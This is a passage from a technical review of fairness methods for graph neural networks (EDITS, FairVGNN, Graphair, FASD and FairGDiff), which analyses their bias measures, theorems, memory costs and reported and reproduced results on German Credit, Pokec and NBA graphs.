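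In the second graph, the features do not differ between men and women. Dong and colleagues added up each person's two features, then put the men with the highest sums in one community, the women with the lowest sums in another, and everyone else in a third. The chance of a link is 5% within each of the first two communities, 1% within the third, and 0.02% between the third and either of the others.

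If the first two communities have 100 members each, the 100 men average about 1 on each feature and the other 400 men about −0.25, so the mean for all men is 0. Aggregation leaves the 100 men near 1, since nearly all their neighbours are in the same community. It averages the other 400 men with the 400 remaining women, who start at about 0.25, so both end up near 0. The mean for men rises to about 0.2 and the mean for women falls to about −0.2, which creates a gap of 0.4 between two groups that previously had the same mean. Only about 57% of the edges would be within-group, against 50% by chance, so a method such as FairDrop, which looks only at whether an edge joins two groups, would have little to correct.

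Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, ran a similar experiment with all four combinations of biased and less biased features and edges, using a two-layer GNN and two sensitive attributes. They measured bias as the distance correlation between the predictions and both attributes, which is zero only if the predictions are independent of the attributes. It was 12.6% when both features and edges were less biased, 17.0% with biased edges, 26.8% with biased features and 27.5% with both biased. They concluded that most bias comes from the features, but their ΔSP results depend on the attribute. For the main attribute, ΔSP was 15.4 points with biased features and 35.9 with biased edges, while for the other it was 29.2 and 11.9.

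### Measuring bias in the data

EDITS needs a measure of bias that doesn't depend on any model's predictions. Dong and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the values in one group must move to match the other group's distribution. Suppose three men have loans of 1, 2 and 6 thousand euros, and three women have loans of 2, 3 and 4 thousand. Pairing the loans in order of size requires the least total movement: 1 moves to 2, 2 to 3 and 6 to 4. The distance is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33, although both groups have a mean of 3. Because the means are equal, the correlation between loan size and s, which FairAug is designed to limit, is zero.

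The attribute bias of a dataset is this distance averaged over its M normalized features:

b_attr = (1/M) · Σ W(X_m⁰, X_m¹),

where X_m⁰ and X_m¹ are the values of feature m in the two groups. Structural bias is the same average after the features have spread along the edges. Dong and colleagues define one round of spreading as

P = α · A_norm + (1 − α) · I,

where A_norm is the adjacency matrix, rescaled for the number of neighbours, and I is the identity matrix. With their setting of α = 0.5, half the weight stays on a node's own value. They then add up the results of one to H rounds, usually giving later rounds less weight. Structural bias therefore measures features and edges together, and editing either can reduce it.

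Song and Palanisamy point out that the Wasserstein distance is sensitive to outliers. If the man with the largest loan had borrowed 60 thousand euros instead of 6 thousand, the distance in the example would be 19.3.

A more basic problem is that EDITS compares the groups one feature at a time. The groups can still be distinguishable when the distance is zero for every feature, contrary to what Dong and colleagues write. Suppose income and loan size each have the same distribution among men and women, but men with high incomes take large loans and women with high incomes take small ones. Both distances are zero, yet someone with a low income and a large loan is probably a woman.

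The Wasserstein distance also doesn't account for how widely values scatter within each group. If two groups' values follow bell curves of the same width, the distance is the gap between their means. When most neighbours are from the same group, averaging narrows that gap but can make the groups easier to tell apart, and this would count as an improvement under this measure.

### How EDITS edits the graph

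EDITS starts from the original features X and adjacency matrix A and repeats three steps, usually for 500 epochs.

EDITS first estimates the Wasserstein distance, because calculating it directly would take too much computation. It uses an equivalent definition, in which the distance is the largest difference between the groups' average scores that any scoring function f can produce, provided that f never changes faster than its input. In the loan example, the best f is a value's distance from 3. The men score 2, 1 and 3, the women score 1, 0 and 1, and the averages differ by 1.33, as before. EDITS trains a small neural network as f for each feature. The network takes a node's value for that feature before spreading and after each of the H rounds. Clipping the network's weights limits how fast f can change, so the result estimates the distance up to an unknown constant factor.

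In the second step, EDITS adjusts the features. It multiplies each feature m by a weight θ_m between 0 and 1, the same for all nodes, and changes the weights to lower

L₁ + μ₁ · ‖X̃ − X‖² + μ₂ · Σ|θ_m|,

where L₁ is the sum of the estimated distances and X̃ holds the reweighted features. The second term keeps the features close to the originals, and the third pushes weights towards zero. After the last epoch, EDITS sets the features with the smallest weights to zero. This final masking matters because a GNN can undo a mere reweighting. If θ_m is 0.5, the distance for that feature halves, but the GNN can double its own weight for it and recover all the information.

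The third step treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as a number that can take fractional values and adjusts these numbers to lower

L₁ + μ₃ · ‖Ã − A‖² + μ₄ · Σ|ã_ij|.

The edited matrix Ã thus stays close to A and has few large entries. After training, EDITS uses a threshold r to convert it back into a list of edges. It adds an edge if its entry exceeds r times the largest increase in the matrix, and deletes one if its entry fell by more than r times the largest decrease. With r = 0.25, the value Wang and colleagues used for German Credit, and a largest increase of 0.08, any missing edge with an entry above 0.02 becomes a full edge. The final edges can therefore differ a good deal from the fractional ones for which EDITS minimized the bias.

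EDITS permanently changes the graph without using the labels. *FairProp* criticizes such changes because edges carry information about both the task and the sensitive attribute s, so correcting one disturbs the other, with no explicit control over the trade-off. The user can limit the total change through μ₁ and μ₃, but cannot stop EDITS from changing edges that help predict the label. On German Credit, lowering μ₃ from 100 to 0.1 reduced ΔSP from 34.2 to 4.0 points and F1 from 82.3 to 79.5.

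### Results across backbones

Dong and colleagues tested EDITS on six graphs with three backbones. UCSD34 is the university Facebook network from FairAug's tests, but here the task is to predict whether a student has a particular major. The first number in each pair is for the original graph and the second for the repaired one.

| Dataset | GCN: AUROC | GCN: ΔSP | GraphSAGE: AUROC | GraphSAGE: ΔSP | GIN: AUROC | GIN: ΔSP |
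| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 74.46 → 71.01 | 43.14 → 2.04 | 75.28 → 73.21 | 26.83 → 8.30 | 71.35 → 71.51 | 18.55 → 1.26 |
| Credit Defaulter | 73.62 → 70.16 | 12.93 → 9.13 | 74.99 → 75.28 | 17.03 → 12.25 | 73.82 → 72.06 | 12.18 → 8.79 |
| Recidivism | 86.91 → 85.96 | 7.89 → 5.39 | 88.12 → 88.15 | 2.42 → 0.79 | 82.40 → 81.55 | 9.97 → 4.98 |
| Pokec-z | 67.83 → 67.38 | 5.70 → 2.74 | 68.00 → 66.37 | 7.10 → 2.89 | 66.74 → 65.64 | 5.20 → 1.90 |
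| Pokec-n | 63.24 → 61.82 | 3.36 → 0.91 | 64.07 → 62.05 | 3.85 → 2.08 | 62.53 → 61.60 | 5.90 → 0.96 |
| UCSD34 | 63.33 → 62.43 | 1.27 → 0.27 | 62.62 → 62.82 | 1.27 → 0.35 | 62.57 → 64.50 | 2.11 → 0.36 |

ΔSP and ΔEO fell in all 18 cases. AUROC fell in 13, by at most 3.5 points, and the average change over all 18 was a loss of 1.0 point. The consistent drop in both bias measures supports the main idea behind EDITS, that one repair can serve several backbones, though the size of the benefit varies. On the repaired German Credit graph, GraphSAGE still had a ΔSP of 8.30 points, while GCN's fell to 2.04.

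Dong and colleagues also take the results as evidence that their two bias measures are valid, since both measures and ΔSP fell on every dataset. But the amounts don't match:

| Dataset | Fall in attribute bias | Fall in structural bias | Fall in ΔSP with GCN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit Defaulter | 77% | 47% | 29% |
| German Credit | 62% | 66% | 95% |
| Recidivism | 59% | 53% | 32% |
| Pokec-z | 23% | 10% | 52% |
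| Pokec-n | 22% | 14% | 73% |
| UCSD34 | 9% | 7% | 79% |

Credit Defaulter had the largest fall in attribute bias but the smallest relative fall in ΔSP. UCSD34 had the smallest falls in both bias measures, but its ΔSP fell by 79%, from a gap of only 1.27 points. A user who tuned EDITS by its own bias measures, as Dong and colleagues did, would learn little about how much fairer the predictions would become.

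The EDITS paper also tests each half of the method separately with GCN on German Credit, Credit Defaulter and the two synthetic graphs, with more features and a label added to the synthetic graphs. Editing only the edges reduced bias more than reweighting only the features on all four graphs, including the synthetic graph whose edges are random and whose bias comes from the features. One possible reason is that extra links between groups can cancel a difference in features even when the original links did not cause it.

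For a sensitive attribute with three values, Dong and colleagues replace L₁ with a sum of squared estimates over all pairs of groups. On a synthetic graph with three communities, this cut both bias measures by roughly half or more and lowered ΔSP for every pair of groups. AUROC stayed at 67.1, while F1 fell from 64.5 to 62.9.

Because EDITS ignores the downstream task, its repairs should also work for tasks other than node classification. *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) tested EDITS on detecting users who spread misinformation in a Twitter graph, with political leaning as the sensitive attribute. EDITS made the detectors more accurate, but it widened the gaps between political groups for three of the four detectors.

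### The memory cost of editing every possible edge

EDITS stores an entry of Ã for every pair of nodes, even though the vast majority have no link, so doubling the number of nodes quadruples the size of the matrix. This explains an apparent contradiction. Dong and colleagues reported results on Pokec-n, but *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* reports that EDITS ran out of memory on that dataset with all three backbones.

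The two papers used different versions of the graph. Dong and colleagues removed users with incomplete profiles, which left 6,185 users and 21,844 edges. The later paper used all 66,569 users and 729,129 edges. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes 0.15 GB for the small graph and 17.7 GB for the full one. Training also needs a gradient for each entry, which doubles the full graph's total to 35 GB, more than the 24 GB on the later paper's graphics card.

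Kose and Shen's earlier paper, *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (2021), reports the same node and edge counts as the EDITS paper for both small Pokec graphs. It describes keeping only users who state both their region and their field of work, and then only the largest connected part of the network. The EDITS results on Pokec therefore apply to about a tenth of the users in the full networks, and these users may differ from the rest because they filled in their profiles.

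EDITS runs out of memory even on a larger graphics card. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), whose first author also led the work on EDITS, tested it on an Nvidia A100, which has at least 40 GB. EDITS ran out of memory on both full Pokec graphs. It could process the 30,000 nodes of Credit Defaulter, but failed on a network of 39,424 researchers. One matrix for that network takes only 6.2 GB, so EDITS probably holds several at once, though the 5,694 features per researcher also take up space. *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) also reports that EDITS ran out of memory on both Pokec graphs.

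The repaired graph can also be large. *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection* reports that EDITS needed to add about 97 million edges to a Reddit graph and again ran out of memory.

### Why a feature's correlation with s can change

FairVGNN avoids this problem by masking features and leaving the edges unchanged, but it still accounts for the edges' effect. Wang and colleagues found that aggregation can change how strongly a feature correlates with s. On German Credit, the seventh feature was almost unrelated to gender in the raw data but became highly correlated with it after a few rounds of averaging. They call this sensitive attribute leakage.

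Averaging over neighbours can change how features rank by the standardized gap from the earlier single-feature calculation. For clients with 16 neighbours, one of them of the other gender, averaging multiplies a feature's gap by 3.5 if the feature varies independently among clients of the same gender, but leaves the gap unchanged if linked clients always have the same value. An independently varying feature whose gap starts at 0.2 therefore ends at 0.7 and overtakes a shared feature whose gap stays at 0.5. In German Credit, links join clients with similar features, but the clients may be more alike in some features than in others.

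The correlations changed much less on Credit Defaulter. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its higher sensitive homophily, 0.96 compared with 0.80 for German Credit. But high sensitive homophily alone makes the factor (1 − 2q)√d larger. Their explanation works only if neighbours also have similar features, which is plausible here because the graph links similar users.

To see whether these changes matter for fairness, Wang and colleagues ran two versions of their test of masking s and the three features most correlated with it. In one they ranked the features by raw correlation, and in the other by correlation after aggregation. These are the results for ΔSP on German Credit:

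| Model | No masking | Masking by raw correlation | Masking by correlation after aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | 29.26 | 8.25 | 6.58 |
| GCN | 35.17 | 11.39 | 8.29 |
| GIN | 13.56 | 3.01 | 1.46 |

The second ranking worked better for all three models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that masking should take aggregation into account. The MLP result weakens this argument, because an MLP doesn't aggregate, so leakage through neighbours can't explain why its ΔSP fell from 8.25 to 6.58. The second ranking may have picked a better set of features. On Credit Defaulter, the two rankings gave identical results for the MLP and GCN.

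### Learning the masks against an adversary

FairVGNN learns a probability of keeping each feature during training, rather than ranking features by correlation. In every epoch it draws ten random masks that each set some features to zero for all nodes, and the GNN computes representations from the masked features and the original edges. A classifier predicts the label from these representations, while a second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict s from them. Because the discriminator receives the representations after aggregation, it can detect group information that only appears at that stage.

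The part that generates the masks has the opposite aim to the discriminator. Its loss is the average over nodes of

(d − 0.5)² + α · ‖m − 1‖²,

where d is the probability the discriminator gives to one of the two groups and m is the mask, with a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each feature masked. If the discriminator is 90% sure of a client's gender, the first term is 0.16; if it is 60% sure, the term is 0.01. The second term counts the masked features, so a larger α makes masking more costly. Neither term contains the label.

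A random choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so training couldn't normally adjust the probabilities behind it. FairVGNN uses a standard solution, the Gumbel-Softmax trick. The trick adds random noise to a score for keeping the feature and a score for masking it, then turns the two into a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the scores.

Wang and colleagues prove that if α is zero and the mask generator and discriminator both reach their optimum, ΔSP is also zero. The representations then have the same distribution in both groups, so any classifier gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions. However, masking every feature also reaches this optimum, because all nodes would have the same representation and the discriminator could only guess. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the masks keep anything useful for predicting the label.

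### Clamping the weights

Adversarial training is often unstable, and some group information may get past the masks. FairVGNN therefore also limits the GNN's weights for features that the masks often remove. If p_j is the share of the ten masks that keep feature j, no first-layer weight for that feature may exceed ε · p_j in absolute value. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.09 for a feature that nine masks keep and 0.02 for one that only two keep. A weight of 0.05 would stay unchanged for the first feature and drop to 0.02 for the second.

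For a single layer that averages over neighbours, a second theorem shows that the difference between the groups' mean representations is (1 − 2q) times the difference in their mean features, multiplied by the layer's weights. Limiting the weights therefore limits this difference. Clamping helps because it shrinks some features more than others. If all weights shrank equally, the spread of the representations would shrink too, and the classifier could scale everything up again.

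Wang and colleagues compared this adaptive clamping with a fixed limit for all features and with spectral normalization, which NIFTY uses. Adaptive clamping had the lowest ΔSP in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and backbone. With GCN on German Credit, for example, ΔSP was 1.71 points with adaptive clamping, 4.54 with the fixed limit, and 3.94 with spectral normalization.

### FairVGNN's results

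Wang and colleagues tested FairVGNN on three datasets, with five runs for each backbone. The table compares it with the plain backbones.

| Dataset | Backbone | AUROC | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | GCN | 74.11 → 72.41 | 73.44 → 70.16 | 82.46 → 82.14 | 35.17 → 1.71 |
| | GIN | 72.71 → 71.65 | 73.84 → 70.16 | 82.78 → 82.40 | 13.56 → 0.43 |
| | GraphSAGE | 75.74 → 73.84 | 72.24 → 70.00 | 81.25 → 81.91 | 24.30 → 1.36 |
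| Credit Defaulter | GCN | 73.87 → 71.34 | 73.67 → 78.04 | 81.92 → 87.08 | 12.86 → 5.02 |
| | GIN | 74.36 → 71.36 | 74.02 → 78.18 | 82.28 → 87.44 | 14.48 → 2.85 |
| | GraphSAGE | 74.58 → 74.05 | 75.28 → 79.94 | 83.38 → 87.84 | 15.65 → 4.94 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 87.08 → 85.68 | 84.56 → 84.73 | 79.02 → 79.11 | 7.35 → 6.53 |
| | GIN | 86.14 → 83.22 | 81.70 → 83.86 | 76.49 → 76.36 | 8.55 → 5.67 |
| | GraphSAGE | 90.71 → 91.56 | 86.72 → 88.41 | 80.99 → 83.58 | 2.16 → 1.14 |

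ΔSP fell in all nine cases, and on German Credit it almost disappeared. The accuracy and F1 scores suggest that this happened because FairVGNN rated almost every client a good risk, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. Its scores are very close to those of a model that approves everyone, which would have an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 82.35. If the test clients have the same mix of good and bad risks as the full dataset, FairVGNN's scores imply that it approved between 96% and nearly 100% of them, depending on the backbone, compared with 78 to 82% for the plain GNNs.

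Something similar happened on Credit Defaulter, where about 78% of users did not default. Accuracy and F1 rose by four to five points with all three backbones, alongside an apparent gain in fairness, but predicting that nobody will default already gives an accuracy of 78% and an F1 of 88. The same calculation implies that FairVGNN predicted no default for 87 to 96% of users, compared with 68 to 71% for the plain GNNs. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, fell slightly with all three backbones. On Recidivism, where the scores show no sign of such a shift, ΔSP fell by only 0.8 to 2.9 points.

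The results also varied between runs. With GCN on Credit Defaulter, ΔSP averaged 5.02 points with a standard deviation of 5.22, compared with a standard deviation of 0.09 for the plain GCN. *FairProp* mentions unstable training as a general drawback of adversarial methods.

### Which parts of FairVGNN matter

In the ablation, Wang and colleagues removed the learned masks, the clamping, or both. Without the masks, there are no probabilities p_j, so the clamping used the same limit for every feature. The table shows ΔSP.

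| Dataset | Backbone | Plain | Neither | Clamping only | Masks only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | GCN | 35.17 | 7.74 | 5.56 | 3.19 | 0.77 |
| | GIN | 13.56 | 5.70 | 2.76 | 3.44 | 0.43 |
| | GraphSAGE | 24.30 | 6.18 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| Credit Defaulter | GCN | 12.86 | 11.91 | 6.94 | 9.05 | 5.02 |
| | GIN | 14.48 | 6.66 | 3.36 | 3.16 | 2.85 |
| | GraphSAGE | 15.65 | 7.27 | 7.23 | 5.09 | 4.94 |
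| Recidivism | GCN | 7.35 | 8.32 | 7.24 | 6.61 | 6.53 |
| | GIN | 8.55 | 7.48 | 6.80 | 5.24 | 5.67 |
| | GraphSAGE | 2.16 | 3.51 | 1.51 | 2.99 | 1.14 |

Using both learned masks and clamping gave the lowest ΔSP in eight of the nine cases, so each seems to help. But on German Credit, most of the reduction occurred without either. With GCN, ΔSP fell from 35.17 to 7.74 without them, which is 80% of the total fall. That version presumably still has the discriminator, which can push the GNN itself to drop group information, much as FairGNN's adversary does. The evidence for the new parts is clearest on Credit Defaulter with GCN, where ΔSP was 11.91 without them, hardly better than the plain GCN, and 5.02 with both. Even this difference is uncertain because results varied widely between runs.

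## Graphair: learning the augmentation by adversarial training

Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced Graphair in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Automated Data Augmentations*. Like EDITS, Graphair learns to change both edges and features, but it does so while a GNN trains on the altered copies. They argue that no fixed rule suits every graph, and that methods such as FairDrop and FairAug can delete so many edges that they destroy a graph's structure.

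### How Graphair makes a view

A two-layer GCN first turns each node's features and links into a list of numbers, its embedding. A small neural network converts the embedding of node i into a second list, u_i, and the probability of an edge between nodes i and j in the new view is

p_ij = σ(u_i · u_j),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A dot product of 2 gives a probability of 88%, 0 gives 50% and −4 gives 2%. Graphair then draws every edge at random with its own probability, so it can add edges as well as remove them.

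Another small network gives each feature of each node a probability of staying in the view. FairAug and FairVGNN mask a feature for all nodes, but Graphair can hide loan size for one client and keep it for another. Because the masks differ between nodes, their pattern can reveal group membership. If Graphair hid loan size only for women, a loan size of zero would identify a client as a woman. Like FairVGNN, Graphair uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick to train through these random choices.

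Like EDITS, Graphair computes a value for every pair of nodes, which takes too much memory on large graphs. Ling and colleagues avoid this on the Pokec networks by training on small subgraphs collected with random walks. Graphair can then process the full networks, but it can change only the edges inside each subgraph. It still took longer to train than the other methods they timed.

### The adversary

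The adversary is a second GCN that tries to predict s from the view. Its score is

L_adv = (1/n) · Σ [s_i · log ŝ_i + (1 − s_i) · log(1 − ŝ_i)],

where n is the number of nodes and ŝ_i is the probability it gives to s_i = 1. This is the average logarithm of the probability the adversary gives to each node's true group. A node contributes −0.11 if that probability is 90%, −0.51 if it is 60%, and −0.69 if the adversary can only toss a coin. Training adjusts the adversary to raise L_adv and the view generator to lower it.

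The score drops further when the adversary is wrong. If it gives the true group a probability of 10%, the node contributes −2.30. The generator can therefore lower L_adv with a view that makes the current adversary predict wrongly but still separates the groups. The adversary can then recover by reversing its predictions. FairVGNN's loss does not reward this because it is lowest when the discriminator's output is 0.5. Chen and colleagues trace the instability of adversarial training partly to uncertainty in the generated masks. Their remedy includes dropping nodes that the model overfits when it is trained for fairness.

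### Keeping the view informative

The third network, the encoder f, is the GNN that Graphair trains for later use. Graphair trains it with GRACE's contrastive loss, L_con, but compares each node's representation in the view with its representation in the original graph instead of in a second view.

The adversary affects the encoder only indirectly. If the view contains no group information, the encoder can match the two representations more closely by ignoring group information in the original graph too. But the contrastive loss still rewards the encoder for keeping information about a user's region, as in GRACE, so a fair view doesn't guarantee that the encoder will be fair.

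The last term, L_rec, penalizes differences between the view and the original graph. It adds the cross-entropy between the real edges and the edge probabilities to the squared difference between the original and masked features, which has its own weight λ. The full objective is

min over f and g, max over k, of α · L_adv + β · L_con + γ · L_rec,

where g is the view generator and k the adversary. In each step, Graphair updates f and g while k stays fixed, then updates k while f and g stay fixed.

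If α is too large, the generator can link every node to every other and mask all features, which defeats the adversary but makes the view useless for any prediction. If β is too large, the view keeps whatever helps identify a node, including its group. If γ is too large, the view is nearly a copy of the original graph, with the same bias. In Ling and colleagues' tests, as β varied between 0.1 and 10, higher accuracy came with higher ΔSP. Setting γ to zero made both worse, so some resemblance to the original graph helped fairness as well as accuracy.

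None of the three terms uses the label, so Graphair can preserve information that distinguishes nodes but cannot favour information useful for a particular prediction task.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ling and colleagues' first theorem concerns a classifier that takes the view as its input. It assumes that no single node contributes more than M to the adversarial loss, ignoring the sign. The printed statement has a wrong sign in one exponent, but the version they prove can be rearranged as

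ΔSP ≤ 1 + (n/n′) · [(1 − e^(−M))/M] · L*,

where n′ is the size of the larger group and L* is the score of the best possible adversary, which is never positive. ΔSP here means the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

The proof uses the classifier as an adversary. If the classifier gives higher scores to one group, a high score is evidence that a node belongs to that group. The best adversary must do at least as well as this one, so a poor L* limits the gap between the groups' scores.

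The limit is loose. If the groups are equally large, the best adversary does no better than chance, and the classifier's probabilities all lie between 5% and 95% (which corresponds to M = 3), the theorem allows a ΔSP of up to 56 percentage points. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, no finite M exists and the theorem allows 100 points.

The argument behind FairVGNN's theorem gives a better result, that ΔSP is zero if even the best adversary can't distinguish the groups. But a small ΔSP is only guaranteed if the best adversary's accuracy is very close to chance. If the groups are equally large and the adversary guesses s correctly for 65% of nodes, a classifier that copies its guesses has a ΔSP of 30 points.

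Neither argument applies to the experiments. Graphair trains against a two-layer GCN, which may miss patterns that a better adversary would find. More importantly, the experiments apply the encoder to the original graph, which still contains all the group information, rather than to the augmented view.

The second theorem is meant to show that the view stays informative. It states that −L_con is at most the mutual information between the original graph and the view, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Since L_con is always positive and mutual information is never negative, this bound holds for any view, even one with every feature masked, so it doesn't guarantee that any information remains. Standard versions can guarantee this because they add the logarithm of the number of nodes compared.

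### The original results

Ling and colleagues trained the encoder without labels, then trained a small classifier on its representations of 10% of the Pokec users or 20% of the NBA players. They chose the settings with the highest accuracy and averaged five runs. The table also includes their ablation, where Graphair changed only the edges or only the features.

| Method | NBA accuracy | NBA ΔSP | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP |
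| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRACE | 70.14 | 7.49 | 68.25 | 6.41 | 67.81 | 10.77 |
| Graphair | 69.36 | 2.56 | 68.17 | 2.10 | 67.43 | 2.02 |
| edges only | 69.36 | 4.95 | 67.04 | 2.34 | 66.62 | 2.36 |
| features only | 66.67 | 4.44 | 69.34 | 5.75 | 68.59 | 3.31 |

Compared with GRACE, Graphair cut ΔSP by 66 to 81% and lost less than one point of accuracy. On all three graphs, it had the lowest ΔSP and ΔEO of the methods compared. On Pokec-z, changing only the edges was almost as effective as the full method, while masking only the features left ΔSP close to GRACE's. On NBA, the full method did clearly better than either part alone.

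The learned views had lower sensitive homophily than the original graphs, and their features were less correlated with s. In one example from the NBA dataset, FairDrop removed most of a player's links, while Graphair removed only one and added a link to a player from the other group. Adversarial training thus led Graphair to much the same strategy that FairDrop and FairAug use by design, although its objective does not explicitly favour mixed neighbourhoods.

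To test Graphair at a larger scale, Ling and colleagues generated a graph with a million nodes. ΔSP fell from 47.1 points with GRACE to 15.6 with Graphair (standard deviation 9.0 over three runs), and accuracy was 60.4% for both. That accuracy is very low for this dataset. The label depends on whether one of a node's two features is above zero, with 20% of labels flipped at random, so a rule using that feature alone would be right 80% of the time. Giving every node the more common label would be right about 58% of the time, with a ΔSP of zero. Accuracy is probably this low because each node has about 550 neighbours, so aggregation almost erases the node's own value. The experiment shows that Graphair can run on a graph of this size, but it provides little evidence about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

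### The reproduction

Nijdam and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations*. They trained on the Pokec graphs for 10,000 epochs, the default in DIG, the code library that contains Graphair. The original paper reports 500. DIG's default for α is 20, which is outside the range of 0.1 to 10 that Ling and colleagues report searching.

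ΔSP came out even lower than in the original paper, but so did accuracy, which was 65.22% instead of 68.17% on Pokec-z and 65.76% instead of 67.43% on Pokec-n. On Pokec-z, this is below every method in the original comparison, the least accurate of which scored 67.07%. Nijdam and colleagues therefore consider the claim that Graphair beats all the baselines only partly reproduced. (Their results table has the baselines' scores for Pokec-z and Pokec-n the wrong way round, so the original table is the safer reference.)

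A lower ΔSP with a lower accuracy could be just another point on the same trade-off curve. It still means that Graphair's small loss of accuracy in the original results depends on the training settings, and a user who runs the library with its defaults may lose considerably more accuracy.

Their ablation on Pokec-z agrees with the original for one half of the method but not for the other:

| Version | Original accuracy | Original ΔSP | Reproduced accuracy | Reproduced ΔSP |
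| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| features only | 69.34 | 5.75 | 69.25 | 6.56 |
| edges only | 67.04 | 2.34 | 57.91 | 5.19 |

Masking features without changing edges gave nearly the same result in both studies, with good accuracy but little improvement in fairness. When Graphair changed only the edges, accuracy was nine points lower in the reproduction and ΔSP was more than twice as high, so the reproduction did not confirm the original finding that edge changes alone achieve most of the benefit on Pokec-z. Accuracy may have been lower because a generator that can't mask features has to distort the edges more to mislead the adversary. The longer training may have made this worse. Both studies found the lowest ΔSP when Graphair changed edges and features together.

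Nijdam and colleagues also extended Graphair to link prediction. Its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was similar to that of other methods when the researchers measured fairness by comparing same-group with different-group pairs of nodes, and better when they considered each combination of groups separately.

A later test was less favourable. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared Graphair with plain contrastive learning on three graphs. Graphair lowered ΔSP from 18.8 to 4.9 points on German Credit, but raised it from 9.6 to 22.7 on NBA and from 2.4 to 5.9 on Pokec-z. Accuracy rose by about one point on each graph. The Pokec-z result isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the sensitive attribute was gender instead of region, but the NBA result is hard to reconcile with the original 2.56.

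### Removing bias by diffusion

Graphair has to train its generator and adversary against each other. *Unbiased GNN Learning via Fairness-Aware Subgraph Diffusion* (Alchihabi and Guo, 2025) also uses a network that predicts s, but trains it first, which avoids adversarial training. Its method, FASD, is based on diffusion models, in which noise is added to data step by step and a network is trained to remove it.

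FASD works on small subgraphs. It uses the trained predictor to find slight changes to the features and edges that would make s easier to guess. It adds these changes and random noise to each subgraph, and trains two networks to estimate what it added. It then applies those networks to the original subgraphs to remove similar bias already in them. Two to five steps worked best in the tests. An ordinary GNN learns from the cleaned subgraphs and makes its predictions on them, whereas Graphair's encoder uses the original graph for prediction.

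On Pokec-n, FASD had a ΔSP of 0.79 points and an accuracy of 66.34%, against 2.02 and 67.43% for Graphair. On NBA, FASD's ΔSP was 0.92 against Graphair's 2.56, with almost the same accuracy. But on Pokec-z, FASD was two points less accurate and had a slightly higher ΔSP (2.28 against 2.10). Graphair's figures here are identical to those in the original paper, so they don't add independent evidence about it.

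The ablation supports the use of the predictor. With random noise alone, ΔSP was 4.81 on Pokec-z, 1.74 on Pokec-n and 3.10 on NBA, all higher than with the full method. But the predictor doesn't account for all of FASD's advantage, since training a GNN on the sampled subgraphs without any diffusion already gave a ΔSP of 2.74 on Pokec-n, compared with 10.77 for GRACE.

### FairGDiff

Wang, Du and colleagues use diffusion to generate a new set of edges. Their method, FairGDiff, needs no labels or adversary. It leaves all features except s unchanged, so it doesn't remove proxy features.

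FairGDiff gives each pair of nodes a value T, which is 1 if the two have the same s and 0 if they don't. For each pair, it then finds the pair with the opposite T whose other features are most similar. If the match is close enough, it copies that pair's T. The copied value is always the opposite one, so the search only decides which pairs to invert, although Wang, Du and colleagues distinguish this from simply inverting T. A learned function then uses the new values and the features to predict which edges the graph would have had, producing a counterfactual graph.

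An encoder compresses the real and counterfactual graphs into lists of numbers, and FairGDiff adds noise to both. A network learns to remove the noise, using T for the real graph and the inverted values for the counterfactual one. The loss is

L = γ₁ · L_factual + γ₂ · L_counterfactual,

where each term measures the error in estimating the noise. The best settings on NBA were γ₁ = 5 and γ₂ = 0.2, which gives the real graph 25 times the weight of the counterfactual one.

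If people tend to link within their group, inverting T favours links between groups instead, so it does not make edges independent of s. The generated graph is neutral only if the two tendencies balance, which depends on the weights and on how many pairs have a close match. In the NBA dataset, the generated graph was close to neutral. Players from the same group were 0.987 times as likely to be unlinked as players from different groups, compared with 0.930 times in the original graph.

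*FAROS*, a related method by Badaoui, Kharouiche and colleagues (2025), needs no new training. It switches the sensitive attribute of a calculated share of nodes while an existing diffusion model generates a graph. They tested it on link prediction, not node classification.

Wang, Du and colleagues tested FairGDiff by training a GCN on the graphs it generated. The table compares this GCN with one trained on the original graph and one trained on the output of an ordinary diffusion model.

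| Dataset | Original: accuracy | Original: ΔSP | Ordinary diffusion: accuracy | Ordinary diffusion: ΔSP | FairGDiff: accuracy | FairGDiff: ΔSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBA | 72.06 | 7.24 | 68.30 | 6.68 | 68.08 | 1.79 |
| Pokec-n | 67.10 | 2.83 | 66.77 | 2.31 | 65.91 | 1.94 |
| Pokec-z | 67.80 | 3.74 | 66.73 | 2.47 | 66.80 | 1.57 |

On NBA, FairGDiff lowered ΔSP by about five points compared with ordinary diffusion, well beyond the variation between runs, and accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy was four points lower than on the original graph, mostly because generated edges replaced the real ones. On the two Pokec graphs, FairGDiff improved on ordinary diffusion by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs. Ordinary diffusion had already lowered ΔSP somewhat, perhaps because it blurred the network's structure.

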